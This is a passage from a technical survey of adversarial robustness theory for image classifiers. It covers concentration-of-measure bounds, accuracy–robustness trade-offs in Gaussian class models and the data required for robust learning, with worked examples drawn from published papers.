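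The mixture forms because gradient steps keep adding a direction that correlates with the label on average. Up to scaling, this direction is the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, and it matches the direction of the shared perturbations in the theorems on orthogonal and clustered data. The mixture appears even with unlimited training data, so overfitting isn't the cause.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training, started from the ordinarily trained network, removes enough of the mixture to make the network robust while changing the weights only slightly. Training on one-step attacks is enough to protect against every perturbation of the same size. Their l-infinity theorem also assumes that the features have small l1 norms. Apart from small adjustments to the exponents, the ordinary network then fails at a perturbation size of about s^−2, while the adversarially trained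 one is robust up to about s^−1.75. The theorem requires s to be at most d^0.399, which is about 25 at d = 3,072, so ignoring constants, the improvement is only about a factor of two.

They also prove that linear classifiers and the linearised networks used to study lazy training can't be robust on some versions of this task, even at a budget of s^−100. Robustness here requires the hidden features to change during training.

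The proof uses a simplified form of training, in which the output weights are fixed and the biases grow on a preset schedule instead of being learned. In experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10, adversarial training similarly changed the learned features only moderately and made the remaining adversarial perturbations look more like parts of real images. Allen-Zhu and Li add that the structure of the data matters as much as gradient descent, since on some simple Gaussian data ordinary training already finds the most robust classifier.

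## Does high dimension make every classifier fragile?

The fragility of random and trained networks comes from their weights, so a different classifier might avoid it. Researchers have also looked for limits on robustness that apply to every possible classifier and depend only on the input distribution. These arguments rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional distributions almost every point lies close to any set that isn't tiny. The resulting theorems are strong in l2, but in l-infinity they guarantee little for small perturbations.

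### The argument

Suppose a classifier misclassifies a set E of inputs with total probability p.

1. Enlarge E by adding every input within distance ε of it.
2. An attacker with budget ε can turn any input in the enlarged set into an error. If perturbations of this size never change the true class, the robust error is the probability of the enlarged set.
3. An isoperimetric inequality gives the smallest probability the enlarged set can have, whatever the shape of E. Every classifier with ordinary error p has at least this robust error.

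For standard Gaussian inputs, whose coordinates are independent with mean zero and variance one, the sets that grow most slowly in l2 are half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a plane. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, from the 1970s, states that

probability of the enlarged set ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With p = 1%, an l2 budget of 2.33 brings the robust error to at least 50%, and a budget of 4.65 brings it to 99%. The dimension d doesn't appear in the formula, but a typical input has length √d. A perturbation of length 4.65 is 8.4% of the input's length at d = 3,072 and 1.2% at d = 150,528. Lowering the error rate helps surprisingly little. With one error in a million, a budget of 7.08 still reaches 99% of inputs.

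Real images aren't Gaussian, but *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies the inequality to images with Gaussian noise added. If a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at a standard deviation of 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within l2 distance 0.23 of an error. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has an l2 length of about 5.5. Across five networks, the median l2 distance at which PGD found errors was close to the largest the inequality allows, so those networks were nearly as robust in l2 around noisy images as their error rates in noise permit.

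### Images from a smooth generator

A neural network can turn Gaussian vectors into realistic images. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that all images come from such a generator, applied to k independent Gaussian numbers. If these numbers move by an l2 distance t, the image moves by at most Lt. Any classifier of images also divides up the space of Gaussian vectors, where the isoperimetric inequality applies. If no class has more than half of the probability, the share of images within distance η of a different prediction is at least

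1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2).

At η = 2L, this is 83%. If the generator preserves typical length, images have length about √k regardless of their number of pixels, so the perturbation is small relative to the image when L is much smaller than √k.

The theorem covers every way of labelling images, including a person's. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, no smooth generator with a large k can describe natural images.

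The theorem allows any norm on the images, but the constant L can't be small when the norm is l-infinity. Each pixel is a function of the Gaussian vector with slope at most L, so by the Gaussian Poincaré inequality its standard deviation is at most L. L is therefore at least the standard deviation of the most variable pixel. If that is 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and the ten classes are equally common, the exact form of the bound can't guarantee that a perturbation of at most 8/255 changes the predicted class for more than about 25% of images.

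### The sphere and the cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove limits that apply even to a classifier that makes no errors. They enlarge the set of all inputs that the classifier assigns to classes other than c, rather than the set of misclassified inputs. If the region for class c covers at most half of the space, this set covers at least half, and enlarging it leaves at most a small volume uncovered. The probability that an input from class c is safe is at most that volume times the highest density of the class relative to the uniform distribution, so the bound is weak for a class concentrated in a tiny region.

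On the unit sphere, the untouched fraction is at most √(π/8) · e^(−(d−1)ε²/2). At d = 3,072, this bound falls to 1% at ε = 0.052, which is about 5% of the input's length in l2. The bound also holds for l-infinity perturbations of the same size, because the l-infinity distance never exceeds the l2 distance. Shafahi and colleagues call the l-infinity guarantees on the sphere much stronger than those on the cube, but the difference comes largely from normalisation. The coordinates of a unit-length input have a typical magnitude of about 0.018, so a budget of 0.052 allows each one to change by almost three times that amount.

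For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, they prove that if a set fills half of the cube, adding every point within ε of it expands it to at least Φ(√(2π) · ε) of the cube, in both l2 and l-infinity. With ε = 1, this is 99.4%. An l2 perturbation of size 1 is small, since the cube's diagonal is 55.4 at d = 3,072, but an l-infinity perturbation of size 1 can turn any image into any other.

At the usual budget of 8/255, the bound guarantees only that a set filling 50% of the cube grows to 53.13%. This is nearly exact, since the images whose first pixel is darker than ½ fill half of the cube, and enlarging this set by 8/255 raises its share to 53.14%. The guarantee is stronger with more classes. For a class spread evenly over a region that fills a thousandth of the cube, the bound implies that at least 23% of its images are vulnerable at 8/255.

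### Dense and coordinate half-spaces

The difference between the norms is easiest to see for a half-space, the set of inputs with w·x ≤ b. A sign step lowers w·x by ε‖w‖₁, while the standard deviation of w·x under a standard Gaussian is ‖w‖₂. Enlarging the half-space therefore raises its probability from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂).

Depending on how the weight is spread over the coordinates, the boundary moves by anything from ε to ε√d standard deviations. With ε = 0.1 and d = 10,000:

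| Weights | Boundary moves by | From 50% to | From 1% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One non-zero weight | 0.1 | 54% | 1.3% |
| 100 equal weights, the rest zero | 1 | 84% | 9.2% |
| Random direction | 8 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| All weights equal in size | 10 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At a budget of order 1/√d, a classifier is thus extremely fragile if its errors fill a dense half-space, but hardly affected if they fill a half-space along a single coordinate.

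Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓ_p-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, prove that no set of Gaussian probability p grows less when enlarged by ε in l-infinity than a coordinate half-space of the same probability. The l2 ball of radius ε fits inside the l-infinity cube of budget ε, so enlarging any set in l-infinity adds at least as much as enlarging it in l2. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the enlarged set has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε). The coordinate half-space attains this minimum because the shortest way into it changes only one coordinate, and such a change has equal l2 and l-infinity norms.

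For a classifier with ordinary error p, the smallest possible robust error under a standard Gaussian is therefore Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε) in every dimension d. If the budget ε shrinks as 1/√d, this minimum tends to p, so concentration of measure alone cannot make every classifier fragile to l-infinity perturbations of that order.

The same result holds for correlated Gaussian pixels if ε is divided by s, the largest standard deviation of any pixel. Such inputs are a linear function of independent standard Gaussian variables, and moving those variables by an l2 distance of ε/s changes no pixel by more than ε. A half-space defined by a threshold on the most variable pixel again attains the minimum.

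Some tasks still require a fragile classifier. If the classes differ only through weak signals spread over many coordinates, as two Gaussian classes can, an accurate classifier needs dense weights.

### How concentrated are real images?

Nobody knows the exact distribution of natural images, so researchers estimate its concentration from samples. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, search for a set that contains at least a chosen share of the images and gains as few more as possible when enlarged. In l-infinity, they cover dense clusters of images with boxes and take everything outside the boxes as the error set. They then measure the share of held-out images that fall in the set and in its enlargement.

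Any set found by the search puts an upper limit on the robust error that concentration can explain. If a set containing 5% of the images grows to only 18% when expanded by the allowed perturbation, then, apart from sampling error, concentration cannot force a classifier with 5% error to have more than 18% robust error. A better search can only lower this upper limit.

Prescott and colleagues lowered it a lot by searching over half-spaces. They start from the directions in which the images vary most and tilt each one towards a coordinate axis, which reduces the l1 norm of its weights. As a check, they ran the method on samples from a 784-dimensional standard Gaussian with a budget of 1. It found a set that grew from 50% to 84.2%, almost exactly the theoretical minimum of 84.1%. The box method found no set whose enlargement left out any of the samples. On images, the two methods gave these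 results:

| Data and l-infinity budget | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.7% → 8.1% | 5.1% → 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.9% → 18.1% | 5.2% → 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.3% → 28.8% | 5.2% → 7.3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.2% → 7.2% | 1.3% → 1.8% |

Trained networks do much worse. Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their sets with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which had 12.7% ordinary error and 53.0% error under attack at 8/255. A set with 14.2% of the images grew only to 29.2%. On MNIST, the network's 10.7% error under attack seemed close to the limit, because a set about as large as its ordinary error grew to 8.3%. The half-space result of 1.8% suggests that the network seemed close to the limit only because the 8.3% estimate was too high.

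In l2, the sets barely grew. On CIFAR-10, one grew from 5.14% to 5.83% at a budget of 0.49, about the usual l2 budget.

These measurements are strong evidence against concentration as the main cause of fragility on these datasets. They don't show that we know how to train a robust classifier. The classifier corresponding to the chosen set would have to be correct on every image outside that set, and nobody knows how to train it. The search also ignores class labels, so it can't show whether images of different classes lie close together.

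### Data or classifiers?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that the fragility comes from the classifiers, whereas theorems of this kind attribute it to the data. Neighbouring pixels become more strongly correlated as resolution rises, so image classes occupy an ever smaller part of the cube, contrary to what the theorems assume. Higher resolution should also make classification easier. They trace the effect of dimension to the networks' gradients, which already grow with d at initialisation.

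Shafahi and colleagues agree that dimension is not the cause of fragility in enlarged images. They replace each pixel of an MNIST digit with a b by b block of copies and prove that the best achievable robustness stays the same, except that l2 distances grow by a factor of b. By the same argument, the l-infinity budget does not change. Ordinary training still gave less robust classifiers on the larger digits. After adversarial training, the l2 perturbation needed to fool the classifier doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem implies for the best classifiers.

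Shafahi and colleagues still think the data matter. CIFAR-10 images and MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have nearly the same dimension, 3,072 and 3,136, and both datasets have ten classes. Yet CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, even after adversarial training. They attribute the difference partly to greater variety within each CIFAR-10 class, which spreads the images more widely. But CIFAR-10 images are also harder to classify without an attack, and the small growth that Prescott and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 gives little support to an explanation based on concentration.

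### The 2026 resolution study

Enlarging images raises their dimension without adding detail, and comparing different datasets changes the task along with the dimension. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by shrinking large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so the input dimension d ranges from 12,288 to 480,000. The three datasets cover 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 30 kinds of dish, and images from ten AI generators, where the task is to identify the generator.

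At each resolution they trained four architectures in four ways: without a defence, with JPEG compression, with denoising, and with adversarial training. This gave 192 networks in total. A gradient attack then looked for the smallest l2 perturbation that changed each correct prediction. The study reports the mean squared change per colour value that was enough for 90% of the images. Converted to root-mean-square changes and l2 lengths, the results for the most robust network at each resolution are:

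| Dataset | Change per value, 64 pixels | Change per value, 400 pixels | l2 length, 64 pixels | l2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI generators | 2.1/255 | 0.4/255 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per value fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8, while √d grew by a factor of 6.25. These networks became more fragile per pixel, but more slowly than the 1/√d rate of random networks, and the l2 length of the perturbation increased. An undefended ResNet-50 did worse on the generator task, where its change per value fell by a factor of 11.5.

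The study did not measure l-infinity distances, which can be much larger than the root-mean-square change if the perturbation is sparse. The attack may also have missed closer errors. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, treats whether a nearby failure exists and whether an attack can reach it as separate questions.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested whether image classes become more tightly packed as resolution rises. For each class, they measured the volume of a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. For the seeds, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths shrank from about 0.45 at 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 pixels. With classes this compact, the cube theorem guarantees nothing at the perturbation sizes in the experiments. The volumes are rough estimates, because most of the 30,000 or more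 images per class were altered copies of a few hundred originals.

The study does not establish whether the extra fragility comes from geometry, the data or the networks. Block averaging, the remedy described earlier for enlarged images, rules out part of the geometric explanation because it also works when the large images contain real detail. A network trained on small images keeps its accuracy when it classifies large images shrunk by block averaging. It is also at least as robust per pixel, because averaging cannot increase the root-mean-square change or the largest change. The best achievable robustness at a given accuracy therefore cannot fall as resolution rises. The study shrank its images by interpolation rather than block averaging, but this probably makes little difference to the argument.

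The high-resolution networks were usually more accurate on unaltered images, so some of their fragility may come from using fine detail that the small images lack. This would fit the results on AI-generated pictures, where the per-pixel decline was largest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that classifying these pictures may rely on weaker cues.

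## How much accuracy does robustness cost when the classes are Gaussian?

A classifier that gets some of its accuracy from weak cues must give up that accuracy if an attacker can erase the cues. Theorists can calculate this loss exactly when the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. The standard model has two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. An input with label y has mean yμ, where μ is a vector with d coordinates, plus independent noise of variance one in every coordinate. Perturbation budgets are measured in units of the noise's standard deviation.

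### The robust error of a linear classifier

For weights w, the margin y w·x has a Gaussian distribution with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂. The sign step lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the robust error is

Φ(−(w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. Without an attack, the best weights are w = μ, and the error is Φ(−‖μ‖₂).

Under attack, the best weights maximise (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁)/‖w‖₂. Giving each weight the same sign as its mean can only help, and the numerator then becomes the sum of (|μᵢ| − ε)|wᵢ|. A coordinate with |μᵢ| below ε contributes a negative amount, so its weight should be zero. For the other coordinates, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the ratio is largest when |wᵢ| is proportional to |μᵢ| − ε. The solution is

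wᵢ = sign(μᵢ) · max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0).

Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding. It drops every coordinate whose mean is smaller than ε in absolute value and shrinks the others towards zero by ε. With these weights, the robust error is Φ(−‖w‖₂). The limiting weights after adversarial training on a single input follow the same rule, with the input in place of the mean.

Suppose that one coordinate has mean 2 and 10,000 others have mean 0.02. The weak coordinates together carry as much information as the strong one, because 10,000 × 0.02² = 2². A classifier that uses all of them has a clean error of 0.23%, against 2.3% for the strong coordinate alone. But a budget of 0.03 is enough to push the mean of every weak coordinate past zero, from 0.02 to −0.01:

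| Budget | Plain mean, robust error | Soft-thresholded mean, clean error | Soft-thresholded mean, robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23% | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| 0.01 | 1.7% | 0.36% | 1.3% |
| 0.02 | 8.1% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 0.03 | 24.6% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 0.04 | 51.1% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

At a budget of 0.03, soft-thresholding lowers clean accuracy by about 2 percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by 22 points. Clean accuracy stops falling once the budget reaches 0.02, where soft-thresholding removes the last weak coordinate.

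Dimension matters because many weak coordinates can together carry as much information as one strong one. With 40,000 weak coordinates of mean 0.01, the clean error is still 0.23%, but half the perturbation budget raises it by nearly as much. If the noise has variance one and the total signal is fixed, the budget needed to erase the weak coordinates' signal shrinks as 1/√d.

### Could a nonlinear classifier do better?

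Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, prove that soft-thresholding the mean gives the best linear classifier for any mean, even when one class is more common than the other. They also prove that this classifier is optimal among all classifiers when μ has a single non-zero coordinate. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, had already shown that for balanced classes with any mean, some linear classifier is optimal against any norm-bounded attacker. No neural network can therefore beat the soft-thresholded mean when the classes are balanced.

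A short argument, which Dobriban and colleagues credit to Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, explains why:

1. Let c be the vector μ with every coordinate clipped to between −ε and ε. The attacker subtracts c from every input with label +1 and adds c to every input with label −1, which the budget allows.
2. The two classes now have means μ − c and −(μ − c), and μ − c is exactly the soft-thresholded mean.
3. No classifier can tell two such Gaussians apart with an error below Φ(−‖μ − c‖₂), so no classifier has a lower robust error than that.
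4. The soft-thresholded linear classifier reaches this value.

This attacker uses only the label and applies the same perturbation to every input in a class. Seeing the individual input therefore gives an attacker no advantage against the best classifier.

With an l2 budget, balanced classes have no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The attack lowers (w·μ)/‖w‖₂ by ε for every w, so the plain mean remains the best choice of w. The accuracy loss in the table above is specific to l-infinity, where the reduction depends on how the weights are spread over the coordinates.

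When one class is more common than the other, there is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in both norms. Suppose that only one coordinate has a non-zero mean, equal to 1, that 20% of inputs are positive, and that the budget is 0.5. The most accurate classifier predicts +1 when that coordinate exceeds 0.69. The most robust one uses a threshold of 1.39, which is above the average of the positive class. This lowers the robust error from 20.8% to 18.6% but raises the clean error from 11.2% to 13.7%. The increase in clean error comes from the rarer positive class, where the share of inputs misclassified without an attack rises from 38% to 65%.

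When a third class lies between the other two, Dobriban and colleagues show that the best classifier of this type either gives it a wide enough region or never predicts it. An attacker can push any input out of a region that is too narrow, so such a region adds no robust accuracy and leaves less space for the neighbouring classes. A tiny change in the class proportions can switch the best classifier from one option to the other.

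### A trade-off that no classifier can avoid

The best-known example of a conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They replace the strong Gaussian coordinate with one that equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d coordinates are Gaussian with variance one and mean ηy, where η is of order 1/√d. If η is at least 3/√d, averaging these weak coordinates classifies more than 99% of inputs correctly, compared with 95% for the strong coordinate alone when p = 0.95.

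An attacker with a budget of 2η can change the mean of every weak coordinate from ηy to −ηy. For d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, this takes a budget of 0.06. The weak coordinates then have exactly the distribution of the opposite class, so no test can reveal the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − a has robust accuracy of at most

a · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The theorem holds for every classifier, regardless of the amount of training data.

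The proof considers inputs whose strong and weak coordinates indicate different classes. Without an attack, this happens only when the strong coordinate is wrong, which is 5% of the time, and a very accurate classifier must then follow the weak coordinates. After the attack, it happens whenever the strong coordinate is right, which is 95% of the time. These attacked inputs look the same as the unattacked ones but have the opposite label, so whatever fraction of the 5% a classifier gets right, it gets the same fraction of the 95% wrong.

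The result depends on the distribution and the budget, and Tsipras and colleagues describe the trade-off as a property of the data distribution. If the strong coordinate is always right, a classifier that uses it alone is perfectly accurate and robust. The conflict also disappears if the weak coordinates are more informative. With η = 6/√d and a budget of η/2, a classifier that averages them is almost perfect on clean inputs and 99.87% accurate under attack.

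Whether real datasets resemble this model is an empirical question. If any two images from different classes in a dataset are more than 2ε apart in l-infinity distance, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest image makes no errors on that dataset, even when each input is perturbed by up to ε. MNIST digits meet this condition for ε = 0.3. Gaussian classes overlap, so they never meet it. But a rule that works on known digits may fail on new ones, and a practical training method may rely on weak cues even where a better rule exists.

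Some evidence suggests that trained classifiers behave as the model predicts. In Tsipras and colleagues' MNIST experiments, an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one gave them none. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness. Adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but it lowered clean accuracy when the full datasets were used.

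### When sample size and dimension grow together

The calculations so far assume that the designer of the classifier knows μ, but in practice the designer has to estimate it from n training examples. If d stays fixed while n grows, the estimation error vanishes and the formulas above apply. Modern models have so many inputs and parameters that this limit can be misleading. Theorists therefore let n and d grow together with the ratio n/d fixed, a setting called proportional asymptotics. Each weight then keeps a substantial error, but averages over the coordinates become predictable, so the robust error converges to a definite number.

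*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) keeps the variance of each coordinate of order one and fixes the l2 length of μ at one. If the mean is dense, its coordinates are of order 1/√d. A fixed budget exceeds all of them once d is large enough, so soft-thresholding sets them all to zero and every classifier has a robust error of at least 50%. A budget that shrinks faster than 1/√d has no effect in the limit. The robust error therefore stays between these extremes only if the budget shrinks at the rate 1/√d. For example, if every coordinate of μ equals 1/√d and the budget is half of that, the best possible robust error is 31% at every d, compared with a clean error of 16%.

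Their theorem gives the limiting robust error of adversarial training for any convex decreasing loss. The formula has the same form as the one for a linear classifier, with limiting constants in place of w·μ, ‖w‖₂ and ‖w‖₁/√d. These constants come from an optimisation problem with eight real variables, however large the dataset is. In simulations with d = 200, the measured errors closely matched the predictions. As n/d increased, the robust error approached the lowest value any classifier can reach, although the proof of this convergence is for l2 attacks.

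Other papers express the same budget differently. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) gives each input coordinate a variance of 1/d, so the input has a length of about one and the l-infinity budget is of order 1/d. Relative to the size of a coordinate, the two budgets shrink at the same rate as d grows.

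### Does the perturbation change the true label?

Robust error counts every changed prediction as a mistake, on the assumption that the correct label stays the same. This assumption is doubtful in the Gaussian model. For the plain-mean classifier in the worked example, the worst perturbation at a budget of 0.03 cuts the odds in favour of the correct class by a factor of about 180,000. An observer who knew both distributions exactly, but didn't know about the attack, would often change their answer too.

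Vilucchio and colleagues separate such cases from real failures of the classifier. In their model, the label depends on a true score w*·x, while the trained classifier uses its own weights ŵ. They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's prediction but not the true score, so the perturbation δ must satisfy w*·δ = 0 and stay within the budget.

This constraint leads to a simple condition. For any number ν, subtracting νw* from the classifier's weights does not affect the damage, so

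ŵ·δ = (ŵ − νw*)·δ ≤ ε‖ŵ − νw*‖₁.

The best such bound uses the ν that makes the right-hand side smallest, and linear programming duality shows that some allowed perturbation reaches it. A label-preserving attack therefore exists if and only if

ε · min over ν of ‖ŵ − νw*‖₁ ≥ |ŵ·x|.

The condition is the same as the ordinary flipping condition, except that this minimum replaces ‖ŵ‖₁. The minimum measures how far the classifier's weights are from the nearest multiple of the true weights.

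If the true weights are (1, −1, 1, 0) in the four-coordinate example from the section on linear models, where ŵ = (2, −1, 0.5, 0) and x = (1, 1, 1, 3), the minimum is 1.5, at ν = 1. The label-preserving flipping radius is therefore 1.5/1.5 = 1, compared with 0.43 without the constraint. The perturbation (−1, 0, 1, 0) reduces the classifier's score from 1.5 to zero and keeps the true score at 1. It leaves the second coordinate unchanged, so the worst case is no longer a full sign step.

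Keeping the true score fixed is stricter than keeping the label fixed. In this example, an attacker who may lower the true score but not make it negative needs a budget of only 0.5. The perturbation (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) brings both scores to zero, and any larger budget lets the classifier's score turn negative while the true score stays positive. Vilucchio and colleagues note that the error from all label-preserving attacks is at least the error from consistent attacks and at most the ordinary robust error.

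In high dimension, the difference between the two radii depends on how well the classifier has learned the true weights. Suppose that the input coordinates have variance one, d = 3,072, and the weights are spread over the coordinates like Gaussian draws. Vilucchio and colleagues' limiting formulas then imply these values:

| Cosine between ŵ and w* | Clean error | Median flipping radius, any attack | Median flipping radius, true score fixed |
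|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14.4% | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 0.015 | 0.108 |
| 0.999 | 1.4% | 0.015 | 0.341 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.015 | none |

The ordinary radius is the same in every row, even for a perfect classifier. In the last row, every successful attack changes the true label, so the small radius is due to the task and not to a defect in the classifier. But for any fixed cosine below one, the label-preserving radius also shrinks as 1/√d when the coordinates have variance one. When d is very large, a slightly wrong classifier therefore still has real adversarial examples close to most inputs.

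More training data helps by bringing ŵ closer to w*. In Vilucchio and colleagues' calculations, the error from consistent attacks fell faster with n/d than the ordinary robust error did. If the true weights come from a continuous distribution, the error from consistent attacks stays above zero at any finite n/d, because even the best possible estimate of the weights has some error. If the true weights are sparse or take only a few values, exact recovery can become possible once n/d is large enough.

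The direction of the remaining error also matters. Weight on a direction in which inputs hardly vary adds little to a typical score, but an attacker can still exploit it. Vilucchio and colleagues found that, for inputs with a few dominant directions of variation, classifiers were more vulnerable when their errors were in the low-variance directions.

### More parameters than the task needs

To study overparameterisation, Vilucchio and colleagues let the label depend on d hidden variables, while the classifier sees p features that are noisy versions of them. When p is larger than d, the extra features in their main example contain only noise. The attacker changes the hidden variables. They tuned both the regularisation and the training budget, then measured three errors as the number of features per training example increased:

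- The ordinary robust error stayed roughly constant or rose slightly.
- The error under consistent attacks, which includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong anyway, fell. It fell faster with more training data.
- The share of inputs that the classifier gets right until a consistent attack flips them stayed roughly constant or rose slightly.

A larger model can thus look more or less robust depending on whether the measure includes its errors on unperturbed inputs. This may explain some conflicting reports about large networks. A trained two-layer ReLU network showed the same trends on the same kind of data.

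The trends reverse when the number of features becomes extremely large, although the proof covers only l2 attacks and l2 adversarial training. In that limit, the classifier's alignment with the true weights tends to zero and its clean error approaches 50%. The third error falls, not because the classifier is better, but because fewer correct predictions remain for an attack to flip. The second error rises because clean error increases by more than the third error falls.

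### One model for many Gaussian tasks

Adversarial training normally has to be repeated for each task. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) asks whether a single model can learn to be robust on new tasks. Transformers can learn in context, inferring a task from labelled examples in the input without changing their weights. Kumano studies a simplified transformer with linear attention. Each task has two Gaussian classes, and a random rotation of the input space makes every task different. The model receives N unperturbed labelled examples and must classify a perturbed input.

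With enough layers, adversarial training on T tasks brings the robust error on any new task of this kind to within order 1/√T + 1/N of the lowest any classifier can achieve. Ordinary training generally leaves a fixed gap, even with unlimited tasks and examples. The gap comes from coordinates with small means and very small variances. The most accurate classifier gives them large weights because they are reliable, but an attacker can overwhelm them with a small change. The gap vanishes if all coordinates have the same variance, which is consistent with there being no l2 trade-off for balanced classes.

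These results use an l2 budget of ε√d, the length of a sign step of size ε. The l2 ball of that radius contains the l-infinity cube and can allow much stronger attacks. In the worked example with one strong and 10,000 weak coordinates, ε = 0.03 gives an l2 budget of 3.0. This exceeds the length of μ, which is 2.83, so the l2 attacker can cancel the entire signal and force an error of at least 50%. The l-infinity attacker can raise the best classifier's error only to 2.4%. The proof also relies on the ball's rotational symmetry, which the cube lacks, so the optimality result does not carry over to l-infinity.

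In this setting, adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data, and the model needs more examples in its input to predict robustly. Kumano proves that ordinary prediction needs one example to come within a fixed distance of the best possible error, while robust prediction needs on the order of √d examples to come within the same distance.

Standard six-layer transformers showed a similar pattern on photographs when they had to separate pairs of classes that were absent from training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised average robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 74.6%.

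## How do data and model size requirements grow with dimension?

In the Gaussian model, a designer who knows the class mean exactly can build the most robust classifier directly. Estimating the mean introduces a small error in every coordinate, and an l-infinity attacker can exploit all those errors at once, so robust learning can take many more examples than ordinary learning.

### One example for accuracy, √d for robustness

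Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, quantify how much more data robustness requires. Their inputs have mean yθ, where y = ±1 is the class label and θ has l2 length √d, so its coordinates are of order one. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). When σ is that large, each coordinate gives little information about the class, and a classifier can predict the class reliably only by combining many coordinates.

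One training example is enough for high accuracy on unperturbed inputs. The weight vector w is the example's input multiplied by its label. The inner product of w with θ is about d and the l2 length of w is about σ√d, so the margin of a new input has mean about d and standard deviation about σ²√d. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is about √d/σ², which stays constant as d grows if σ = c·d^(1/4). If c is small enough, the error is at most 1%.

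The designer averages n examples, so w equals θ plus noise with standard deviation σ/√n in each coordinate. This noise hardly changes the mean margin, because its signs are unrelated to those of θ. But it increases ‖w‖₁, and the attack lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁. If the coordinates of θ are all +1 or −1, perfect weights have an l1 norm of d, while very noisy ones have an l1 norm of about 0.8dσ/√n. To keep the attack from cancelling the mean margin, n must be at least of order ε²σ², which is ε²√d at the highest noise level.

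For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528, and one example gives 1% ordinary error at σ = 12.9. A budget of 0.25 is only 2% of that noise level, yet the formula for the robust error of a linear classifier gives:

| Training examples | ‖w‖₁/d | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 1.0% | 99.99% |
| 5 | 4.7 | below 0.0001% | 81% |
| 10 | 3.4 | below 0.0001% | 12% |
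| 14 | 2.9 | below 0.0001% | 0.9% |

At CIFAR-10's dimension of 3,072, with σ = 4.8, five training examples bring the robust error below 1%. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant times ε²√d examples suffice for perturbation budgets ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, and that one example suffices for smaller budgets.

Accuracy and robustness don't conflict here. A designer who knew θ could build a classifier that makes almost no errors with or without the attack, so the whole difficulty lies in estimating θ.

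### Why no learning method avoids the cost

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method does much better than averaging. They draw θ from a standard Gaussian and set σ to a constant times d^(1/4). If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning method has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2. For large d, this is close to ½, the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

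The proof uses an attacker who moves the two classes on top of each other, as in the previous section, but who knows only the training data and not θ:

1. Given the training data, the best estimate of θ is its posterior mean. Each coordinate of this estimate has variance n/(σ² + n), which is small when n is much less than σ².
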